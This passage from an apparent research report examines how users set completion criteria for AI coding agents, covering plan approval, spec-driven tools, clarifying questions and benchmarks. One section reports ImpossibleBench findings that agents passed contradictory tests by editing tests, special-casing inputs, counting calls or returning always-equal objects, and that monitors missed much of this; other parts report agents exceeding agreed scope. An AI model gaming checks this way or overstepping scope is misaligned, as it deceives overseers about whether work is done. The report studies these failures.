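Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison. It built the classifier, commissioned the test, and published the results to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In the same article, it says that customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). It reports how many dangerous commands the classifier blocked in the study, but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their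 own files.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. Either way, fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the detection rate was only 17% even early in the session.

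Part of the problem may be that the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of file-related incidents with agents, linked 105 of them to user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust. Participants also saw agents do more than asked without exceeding their permissions. In the CSV example, an agent allowed to edit the project could rewrite the query code without violating any technical restriction.

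### One plan instead of many commands

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, so fatigue should be less of a problem. Some evidence suggests that people also take the larger decision more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. But this gap doesn't show that users catch more mistakes in plans, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, while rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a change. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 13.6%.

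A plan also gives the person approving it more information than a prompt for a single action does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks abstract plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that agents show for approval, well above the single line of raw command text in most prompts. The manager who sees "rewrite the query code" between two other steps can ask why the export needs it, but would learn much less from a prompt to edit one file forty minutes into the work.

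But the user approves the plan before anyone has seen its consequences. The agent may not yet know that the query code is awkward to reuse, and the manager may not remember that the monthly emails depend on it. When a user approves an individual command, the agent already knows exactly what it wants to run. Approving a plan also covers many actions at once, so a mistake the user misses can affect the whole run. Omissions are probably the hardest mistakes to see. The flawed currency plan mentioned both transactions and looked complete, and participants had to work out that the assistant would skip one.

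I think is a natural conclusion that the two kinds of approval suit different decisions.

The user can judge the scope of the work, the exclusions and the completion criteria before any code exists, so it makes sense to approve them as part of the plan. Separate approval prompts make more sense for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or changing a live system, especially if the prompts are rare enough that the user still reads them. Some teams require approval at every stage of a project, as in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026).

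### The same tasks with and without plan approval

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have run coding agents on the same tasks with and without a person approving the plan. The closest is a study by Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, which tested a plan mode for spreadsheets. Each of the 24 participants did one task with plan mode and a similar one without it, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. Half built a personal budget and a schedule, and the others used a large table of data to choose a vacation and a movie. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed at most seven one-sentence steps.

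The finished spreadsheets had similar content with or without a plan. Planning mainly led participants to explain what they wanted earlier. They expressed about 6.5 distinct requirements per task in both modes, but without a plan 35% of these came up only after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 10% in plan mode. Tasks took longer with planning (10.4 minutes against 8.8), although the agent generated about a third less text. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, while only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw.

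Plan mode may also reduce scope creep. The median budget had 4.5 tables with plan mode and 10.5 without, though the difference in actual content was much smaller. Only about six people built a budget in each mode, and the researchers didn't ask whether the extra tables were unwanted. Participants generally preferred plan mode, but they had received a longer introduction to it, and Microsoft has since released the feature in Excel. The user can correct the agent at any time during a 15-minute task. Getting requirements from the user early should matter more when the agent will work alone overnight, but this study couldn't test that.

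Experiments on coding agents have instead varied the plan without involving a person. In *DCAS* (2026), a smaller model running in Claude Code solved 42.8% of its tasks without a planning step and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain may come largely from the stronger model's knowledge of how to solve the task, which a user's approval wouldn't add. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) describes a harness that holds back the agent's first edit until it has received a plan. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, however, and note that they can't estimate an effect on success.

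Experienced developers use plans to keep control of agents but have mixed opinions on writing plans together with an agent, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which drew on 13 observations and a survey of 99 people. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing how quickly a project accepts changes, and how often it later reverses them, with and without a plan file. Developers may write plans mainly for difficult changes, which would bias that comparison. A more direct test would plant an error in a plan, as Anthropic's vendor did with a command, and count how many developers notice it before approving the plan.

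## Specification-first tools: Kiro and Spec Kit in use

A plan usually mixes the result the user wants with the steps the agent will take. Specification-first tools separate these into two documents, which the user can correct before the agent writes any code. Kiro is Amazon's coding environment, and Spec Kit is an open-source set of templates and commands from GitHub that works inside about 34 coding agents. Their makers call the approach spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the aim as making the specification the "source of truth" from which the code derives.

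### From a request to a task list

The user describes a feature in ordinary language, and Kiro drafts three files. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, "requirements.md" holds user stories and acceptance criteria, "design.md" covers the technical architecture, and "tasks.md" holds the implementation plan. In the standard workflow, the user approves each file before Kiro writes the next. For the CSV export, the requirements might begin with a sales manager who wants to open a report in a spreadsheet. The design would explain how the export gets its data, and the task list would split the work into steps such as writing the file and adding a button. Each task lists the numbers of the requirements it serves. The user can run the tasks one at a time and review the changes after each.

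The acceptance criteria follow EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a set of sentence templates that Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. The template for events links a trigger to a required response. Check 2 from the CSV agreement would become:

> WHEN a customer name contains a comma, THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the name in one cell of the exported file.

A sentence in this form is easy to turn into a test because it states the situation to create and the result to look for. Kiro can derive such tests from the requirements, but the tests are optional. EARS helps less with the rest of the CSV agreement because its sentences describe the finished system, whereas "do not edit the query code" and "stop once both checks pass" are instructions to the agent. The manager could write that the system shall leave the monthly totals unchanged, but only after realizing that the totals were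 at risk.

A Spec Kit project starts with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. For each feature, the user then runs a series of commands inside the coding agent. "Specify" produces the requirements and acceptance criteria, "plan" produces the technical design, and "tasks" produces a checklist that the agent works through. The files also contain checklists for unanswered questions and violations of the constitution. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compares these to a definition of done for each step, but points out that a model interprets them, so nothing guarantees that the agent will follow them. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six such frameworks, calls this reliance on the agent's interpretation Spec Kit's greatest weakness.

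OpenSpec, an open-source tool from Fission AI, is lighter. It keeps one specification for each part of the system and writes a short separate one for each change, which it later merges into the main document. Agarwal and colleagues compared what the documentation of these tools prescribes with the files that developers publish on GitHub:

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Between phases | User runs each step | None required |
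| Check of the code against the specification | Optional tests derived from requirements | On request | On request |
| Median length of a specification | 877 words | 1,286 words | 334 words (open changes) |
| Specifications with at least a section on implementation | 75% | 88% | 55% (open changes) |
| Repositories found | 12,497 | 10,619 | 8,926 |
| Repositories in the study's sample | 13 | 71 | 165 |

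The sample includes only repositories with some popularity, an open-source license and at least ten saved changes to their specifications. Kiro's percentages come from just 13 qualifying repositories. The second row matters most for premature completion because, in all three tools, the agent can finish a task without anyone checking the code against the specification.

### What developers write, skip and skim

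The study by Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, is the broadest account of how people use these tools. Between May and September 2026, the researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a specification tool. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. To see what people do as well as what they report, they collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories, and a separate set of Kiro files. They then selected 266 active repositories for closer study.

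The interviewees agreed that a specification should describe what to build, including the purpose, expected behavior, acceptance criteria and limits such as out-of-scope items. They disagreed about whether it should also describe how to build it. Most tool makers kept implementation details out of the specification, while most tool users included them, often because the agent could not infer an internal interface or a team convention. The published files look more like the users' practice. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to check 1,000 of them for implementation details, which appeared in an estimated 77.6%. Three quarters of those named specifics such as functions, file paths or library versions. These can change when a developer reorganizes the code without changing its behavior, so a detailed specification probably goes out of date sooner.

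Few practitioners wrote a specification for every task. They commonly skipped specifications for small tasks, bugs, prototypes and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for the full process when a live system needed an urgent fix. The repositories fit this pattern. An estimated 82% of their specifications described new features, and only 16.5% described bug fixes (a file could count as both).

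Many practitioners did not read the specifications closely either. Agents drafted nearly all of the specifications. Seven interviewees reviewed them in full, seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five mainly left review to other agents. The most relevant group for long tasks is the ten interviewees who approved a specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. Only three of those ten reviewed the specification in full. The repositories show little review by a second person, although such review can happen outside GitHub. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines.

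If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. Suppose a manager wants a CSV export of only the filtered rows, but Kiro writes a requirement to export every row in the database. It would then build and test that version, and every test would pass. The manager could have caught the mistake by reading that one sentence in the requirements.

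Reading or setting the acceptance criteria may be the most useful part of the review. Eleven interviewees defined the criteria or tests themselves or reviewed the agent's tests. Two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. With so few people this is only suggestive, and Agarwal and colleagues say they can't show that these practices prevented defects.

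### Reported gains and what they cost

Of the 21 interviewees, 18 said that specifications made the agents' work more reliable. Tool users described less debugging and rework, and larger tasks that needed less supervision. These benefits are all self-reported, and the repositories contain no measure of them. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about a practice they used, and some used a tool they had built. Models also improved while the interviewees were adopting the practice, and one participant who reported the gain attributed it largely to better models. Another found direct prompting "way better" than detailed plans.

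The clearest comparison comes from a Reddit post by a team that had worked both with and without a specification. Runs with one typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run, and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code." This is only one team's account, and it doesn't describe the tasks or how the team judged the results.

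Fourteen interviewees raised token or model costs as a problem, and ten mentioned extra time. Seven said they saved tokens or rework later. A user whose employer pays for tokens may accept this trade more readily than someone who pays personally. The long documents also took effort to read, although some tool makers found a concise specification easier to review than code.

Specifications did not reliably keep agents within the agreed scope. Eight interviewees reported that agents departed from the specification while implementing it. One said the agent "starts doing all kinds of stuff that I didn't ask it to do." Tools can check for such departures, but one tool maker said a command for verifying the code against the specification worked only about half the time.

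Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from developers thinking through the goal before delegating, and less from the agent having a document to follow. Some participants noticed what they had left undecided only when they read the agent's draft. If that explanation is right, a user who approves a draft unread would miss most of the benefit, and a short conversation might achieve as much as three long files. To test this, the researchers propose an experiment in which developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, write one but withhold it, or write none, with the tasks otherwise the same.

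### Correlations with defects and rework

Hill's working paper *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) draws on 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. Hill measured specification through indicators such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. A linked issue, however, may contain only a one-sentence complaint and no acceptance criteria. Agarwal and colleagues cite the study but do not report its results on defects or rework. They caution that the results are not directly comparable with their own because Hill did not look for files from tools such as Kiro.

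A correlation in such data could mislead in either direction. As with plan files, developers may write more for difficult changes, which produce more defects anyway, and this would make specification look harmful. But disciplined teams may both write better descriptions and test their code more thoroughly, which would make specification look useful even if only the testing reduced defects. Developers can also write a pull request description after coding, so structured requirements in it don't prove that anyone agreed on them first.

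Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, rated the specification documents of 114 open-source repositories from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as whether the requirements are unambiguous, complete and verifiable. The EPIC framework consists of 40 recommended practices that they derived from the best examples. A majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed endorsed every practice.

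Several of the practices concern completion criteria and exclusions. One repository set a target of at least 80% test coverage (the share of code that the tests run) and included a command that fails below that figure. Another recorded that a feature "does NOT capture visual layout or screenshots", which limits what the product will do. A third prohibited changes to the settings for a scheduled process, which limits what the agent may change. EPIC also has a quality called "scope discipline", but this mostly means keeping required behavior separate from implementation decisions. A specification could score well on it without naming any files that the agent should leave alone.

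Repositories in the top third for specification quality devoted 11.8% of their commits to bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. Their median code complexity was also 15% lower. But they had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, so they may have been better-established projects with more people to review the work. The researchers identified bug fixes by commit messages that began with words such as "fix" or "hotfix", so the counts depend on how each project words its messages. A project that adds many features will also have a lower share of fixes even if it has just as many bugs. Results for the density of bugs and security flaws in the code were mixed. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses for later research, which seems right.

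### The same features with and without a specification

In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) avoided most of these problems by running the same tasks under different workflows. They chose 32 features for five open-source projects and had agents attempt each one in four ways, for 128 runs. In the baseline, the agent received the request and started coding. In the full Spec Kit workflow, it first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list. The other two conditions were these same workflows with automatic checks added. Before a phase, a read-only step searched the project for relevant files and conventions. Afterwards, another step looked for problems such as a plan referring to files that don't exist.

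All the agents used the model MiniMax-M2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each result from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability, and the researchers averaged the four scores.

| | No specification | Full Spec Kit workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Without added checks | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| With added checks | 3.50 | 3.66 |

The specification alone changed the average score by 0.05 points, and the paper reports no significance test for this difference. Scores rose in three projects and fell in the other two, from 3.75 to 3.35 in Airflow and from 3.21 to 3.10 in FastAPI. Runs with a specification had a limit of 90 minutes instead of 40. Among the timed, completed runs, the full workflow took about 24 minutes and the baseline about 14, though these figures may not cover the same tasks.

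The added checks raised the AI judge's score for the full workflow by 0.15, a statistically significant gain. However, people who compared anonymized results from six of the tasks preferred the version without the checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, and called 33 ties. The sample is too small to show that the checks made the code worse, but the votes are a reason to be careful with an AI judge's score, especially when the gain is only 0.05.

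The evaluation counted a run as successful if it produced a pull request that changed at least one file and finished without a critical error. It didn't measure scope, because the judge had no separate score for unrequested changes and nobody recorded how long an agent continued after the feature worked. Between 99.7% and 100% of the projects' tests passed, so the agents rarely broke anything those tests covered. Damage the tests didn't cover, like the shifted monthly totals in the CSV example, would not have shown up.

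The study also provides little evidence about agreement between a user and an agent, because the harness approved every plan automatically. Its result applies to agents that write specifications for themselves. A person correcting wrong requirements might have produced a larger gain, but their time would have added to the cost.

### How a specification can enlarge a task

Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro on a small bug in September 2025 and published her account in October. Kiro turned the bug into four user stories with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. One story called for code that would handle unusual inputs and stay "robust when new category formats are introduced."

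A bug fix doesn't normally include support for formats that don't exist yet. But once the user approves a specification that contains that story, an agent that builds the support is doing what the user agreed to. Scope creep is harder to recognize as a violation when it is in the specification rather than the code. It also delays completion, because the agent has to satisfy 16 criteria when one test of the original bug might have been enough. The CSV export could grow in the same way if Kiro added stories about very large files or other export formats and the manager approved them because they sounded sensible.

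Böckeler had similar trouble with Spec Kit. She used it for a medium-sized feature that summarized data from an existing dashboard, and it produced many repetitive files for her to review. She never finished the implementation. In the time it took to run and review Spec Kit's steps, she thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance and felt more in control. Spec Kit's research step had correctly described existing classes, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and generated the classes again. In another case, the agent overapplied an article of the constitution and did far more than she wanted.

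Her trial is one developer's experience with early versions of fast-changing tools, and she didn't repeat the tasks without a specification. She describes how much the document grew, but not how much extra code Kiro wrote as a result. Still, her case shows that an agent can write scope creep into a specification. People who skip specifications for small jobs cite similar problems. One Reddit user in the study by Agarwal and colleagues called the frameworks too verbose for smaller changes.

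### Lighter tools and selective use

Defenders of specification-first work can reply that Böckeler used a process designed for features on a small bug. Her own conclusion is similar. She often writes some form of specification before giving work to an agent, and she wants tools to offer different workflows for different sizes of task. Kiro now does this to some extent. Its documentation lists a separate type of specification for bugs, which replaces the usual requirements file with an analysis of the bug. Kiro also offers Quick Spec, which asks clarifying questions at the start and then produces all three files without stopping for approval. Kiro recommends it for well-understood features when the user trusts the output.

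Quick Spec saves the user time, but it doesn't necessarily make the specification smaller. It also removes the points where the user could strike out an unwanted story. For a bug like Böckeler's, the user would go straight to a task list that might already include the future formats. The questions at the start could still prevent this if one of them was about the limits of the fix.

OpenSpec's documents are shorter and easier to read in full. Their median length is 334 words, which takes a minute or two to read, compared with about five minutes for Spec Kit's median of 1,286. The difference may partly reflect what developers use each tool for. No published comparison has given both tools the same small bug to see which one adds more requirements. Six of the 21 interviewees had switched to lighter, more customizable or more open tools, which suggests that the heaviness of their earlier tools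 bothered them.

Writing specifications only for some tasks avoids the overhead on the rest, but a task's size is a poor guide to its risk. The CSV export looks like a small job and yet puts the finance department's figures at risk. Eight interviewees decided whether to write a specification based on the task's size or complexity, while seven considered risk or uncertainty. One of those seven said the specification should be as rigorous as a failure would be serious. By that standard, a large prototype that nobody depends on needs little or no specification, and a two-line change to a payment system should have a written exclusion.

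Developers can still agree on completion criteria without following the full process. For Böckeler's bug, a test that reproduces the fault and a sentence ruling out new formats would probably have been enough.

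## Acceptance tests and client questions before coding

A short agreement works only if it contains the right criteria, and users may not think of them unprompted. The manager in the CSV example knows that some customers have commas in their names but has no reason to mention it. An agent can learn such details by asking questions in ordinary language, or by showing the user a proposed test and asking whether it is right.

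### Using tests as questions

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a workflow called TiCoder, in which the user answers questions about tests before seeing any code:

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
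3. The system runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. It shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half.
5. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or says that the function has no defined result for that input. In one version, a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output.
6. The system discards every program that conflicts with the answer and goes back to step 4 with the rest.

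After a set number of questions, or when no tests are left, the user receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the surviving programs.

To choose a test in step 4, the system counts how many programs pass and fail each candidate, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that half the programs pass scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A test that every program passes scores 0 because accepting it eliminates nothing.

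The paper's running example is a function that should return "true" only if a string consists of two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. Suppose the model writes three programs. Program A allows capital letters and extra groups, program B allows extra groups, and program C is correct.

| Proposed test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello_world" gives true | Passes | Fails | Fails | 1/2 |
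| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | Passes | Passes | Fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |

The first two tests tie. If the user sees "aa_bb_cc" first, they reject the test because the string has three groups. That eliminates A and B and leaves only the correct program. If the user sees "Hello_world" first, rejecting it eliminates only A. The "aa_bb_cc" test then splits the remaining two programs evenly, and rejecting it eliminates B.

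Before the user answers anything, the system would rank A first because A passes all three tests, including the two wrong ones. The user's answers correct this ranking, but a mistaken answer does more damage than no answer. For example, if the user mistakenly accepted "aa_bb_cc", the system would eliminate C, the only correct program.

### How much the answers helped

An earlier paper on the workflow, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used simulated answers and left a study with real users for later. Fakhoury and colleagues ran one with 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft employees and academics. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five, which came from GPT-3.5 or the reference solution. In one task they saw all five programs immediately. In another they first judged two proposed tests, and in the third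 they supplied the expected outputs for two test inputs.

Participants got 40% of tasks right without tests, 64% when they supplied outputs, and 84% when they judged tests. Only the improvement from judging tests was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of test, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

Judging an example seems to be easier than producing one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 as the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 correctly accepted it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrongly said 3. However, Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people may also accept a wrong answer more readily when the system proposes it.

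The study was small, and its design helped TiCoder somewhat. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four left to check. The method is meant to narrow the choices this way, but a real model might not propose such useful tests.

For a larger evaluation, the researchers replaced the user with a program that answered from the reference solution and never made a mistake. They used two collections of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and had each model write 100 programs and 50 tests per exercise. The table shows, for some of the models, how often the top-ranked program was correct.

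| Model and exercises | No answers | One answer | Five answers | Five answers, with corrected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 21.4% | 32.8% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

These gains come from choosing better among programs the model had already written. For 91% of the HumanEval exercises, code-davinci-002 produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts, but a random attempt was correct only about 30% of the time. Because the simulated user never made a mistake, the figures are an upper limit on what real users could achieve with this setup. These models are also old, and current ones probably have much less to gain on exercises this short.

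The researchers gave GPT-4-32k all the scoring tests in its instructions, and it still got only 70.4% of the HumanEval exercises right. With TiCoder, a single answer about a test brought it to 76.1%, because the system ran the test and discarded the programs that conflicted with the answer. Today's coding agents can run tests themselves, but the result still seems relevant because including a test in the instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent's work will pass it.

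TiCoder is harder to apply to a task that takes two days, since generating 100 complete versions would cost too much. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when users can't judge the tests, for example because the tests require complicated setup. An agent could still borrow the idea by comparing interpretations of the request before writing any code. To rule out one of the two interpretations in the CSV example, it might show the manager a filtered report with 40 rows and ask whether the file should have those 40 or all 2,000 in the database.

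### Asking the client before coding

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary questions on much larger tasks. Its benchmark contains 100 software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. An agent first questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help.

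To create the tasks, GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from each client's initial request and recorded conversation with the freelancer, inferring some from context. The researchers then gave the agent an incomplete request and a folder of starter code and data, and kept the full requirements for the simulated client. They replaced the client's accounts and online services with local substitutes. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

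The projects have 512 requirements, between three and seven each. Every requirement has acceptance tests and a question with a reference answer. One requirement, for example, is that the application should return an empty list when a filter matches nothing. The starter code did not pass the tests for any requirement. The researchers also confirmed that the tests accepted a different but correct implementation of each project and rejected one with a deliberate error.

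The simulated client was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cost far less to run than GPT-6 Astra in this study. It answered specific questions in full but did not volunteer unrelated requirements. If an agent asked for everything at once, the client asked which part to discuss first. A second copy of Luna, the supervisor, checked each reply before the agent saw it. The supervisor requested changes to replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. As a result, 46% of those replies went from wrong to right and 2.9% went from right to wrong.

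The agent could ask any number of questions and decided when to stop. The researchers then saved the conversation and used it to start two separate runs. In one run the agent built the software, and the project counted as a success only if it passed every acceptance test. In the other run the agent answered the questions about the requirements, earning half a point for a partly correct answer. The runs had to be separate because a question such as "What happens when the filter matches nothing?" could remind the agent to handle that case in its code.

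| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score for understanding | Individual requirements met | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
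| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

The ranking at the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's 67% runs from 58% to 76%, which includes the results of the next two models. Astra also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage. The difference between project and requirement scores is more informative than the ranking. Astra met almost nine in ten requirements but still failed a third of the projects, because a project fails if it misses one requirement.

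To see how much the questions helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models on the same projects under three conditions. Luna completed 6% of projects when it couldn't ask anything, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% in the same three conditions.

This is strong evidence that agents build more correct software when they have better criteria, since the model and the projects stayed the same. But the effect may be smaller with real clients. The acceptance tests pass only if the software has the right commands, inputs and outputs, and an agent that couldn't ask questions often had no way to know them. A human client might accept a program that uses a different but sensible name for a field, while an automatic test would fail it. Such mismatches may partly explain why agents that couldn't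 ask questions scored so low.

### Agents that stop asking too early

The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but by the time they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These figures exclude partial explanations and conversations with an unusually high or low number of questions. Agents could also work out some of the remaining details from the files. But the gap between 49% and 75% for Luna suggests that many of the missing details mattered.

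An agent may therefore still not know enough when it stops asking questions. Asking it to list its remaining assumptions might help, but this study didn't test that. The client's narrow answers also made the agents' job harder. A helpful human client might mention the refund rules when asked about cancellations, though many people would answer only the question, as this client did.

Even when the client answered a question, the agent didn't always understand the answer. For requirements that the client had fully explained, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the agents' later answers were wrong, and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. Agents also sometimes understood a requirement but failed to build it. In one project, Luna correctly answered that invalid historical data should cause an error and a valid empty history should not, but its program converted the invalid data into an empty list before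 checking it and reported no error. An acceptance test caught this bug, which asking the agent to repeat the requirement would have missed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents should keep asking questions while they code. Luna completed 26% of projects this way, compared with 49% when it asked everything first, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 13% compared with 39%. Both models also understood the requirements less well. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. It may instead be that agents ask fewer or worse questions when they can start coding immediately. The comparison covers only two inexpensive models, and stronger ones might be better at asking questions while coding.

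The result is encouraging for long unattended tasks because the user only needs to be available at the beginning. An agent should still pause sometimes, however. The CSV agreement requires the agent to ask a question if it can't pass the checks without editing the query code, and that question may be impossible to answer before the work starts.

### When agreed tests become the goal

Even after the user and the agent agree on tests, the agent can pass them without doing what the user wanted. For example, it might edit a test or write a program that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. No solution that follows the specification can pass the original tests, so every pass shows that the agent violated the specification or tampered with the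 tests.

The researchers started with two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of reported bugs in real projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. One was to change a single expected value, so that a function that should count two numbers in a range, for instance, had to return three. The other was to add a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same input needed two different results. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed altered tests that either the original solution or unchanged code could pass.

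The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent puzzles. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

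The Claude models got more than 79% of their passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some programs returned special answers for the test inputs, and others counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything the test compared it with.

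These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where it is usually possible to pass the agreed tests. They also describe models from 2025, and later models may behave differently. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the problem still existed in June 2026, because the model's time horizon was more than twenty times as long if runs with cheating counted as successes.

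Changing what agents were told and allowed to do made a large difference to how often they passed tasks with contradictory tests. The table shows the pass rates before and after each change.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
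| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions for the puzzles were to implement the function and "pass all tests". The strictest were to stop if the tests were flawed and not to adapt the code to pass them. The strictest wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. On SWE-bench, stricter wording had much less effect. One reason may be that the harness kept sending agents back to work after each failed attempt, even though their instructions were to stop. When the researchers let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, the OpenAI models' cheating fell sharply, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

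The stop rule in the CSV agreement gives the agent a similar way out, provided the harness lets it pause. The rule tells the agent to pause and ask if it can't pass both checks within the agreed limits. If the rule said only "stop once both checks pass", an agent with a faulty test would have to keep trying or cheat.

Users can also restrict access to the tests. Hiding them reduced cheating to almost zero but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making them read-only restored most of that performance and stopped the agent from editing them, though it could still write special answers for the test inputs. As a compromise, users could show the agent the criteria and some examples but keep a few others for the final check. The manager might put "Smith, Jones and Co." in the agreement and test the finished export with a different name.

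Some harnesses have a separate evaluator agent apply the agreed checks, but a model that only reads another agent's work may miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues' monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating in the puzzles but only 42% to 65% in the SWE-bench tasks. An evaluator that also runs the software on new examples doesn't have to rely on spotting the cheating in the code.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

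Even good questions at the start won't uncover every requirement. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent has to implement new requirements without breaking earlier ones.

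The FeatureLoop benchmark has 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task has two to eight stages, and the agent works on the same code throughout. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for instance, the user first asks for a menu for creating connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. At each stage, the benchmark tests everything the user has requested so far and the features that worked before the task began.

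Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions, all in Claude Code. The requirements and final tests were the same each time.

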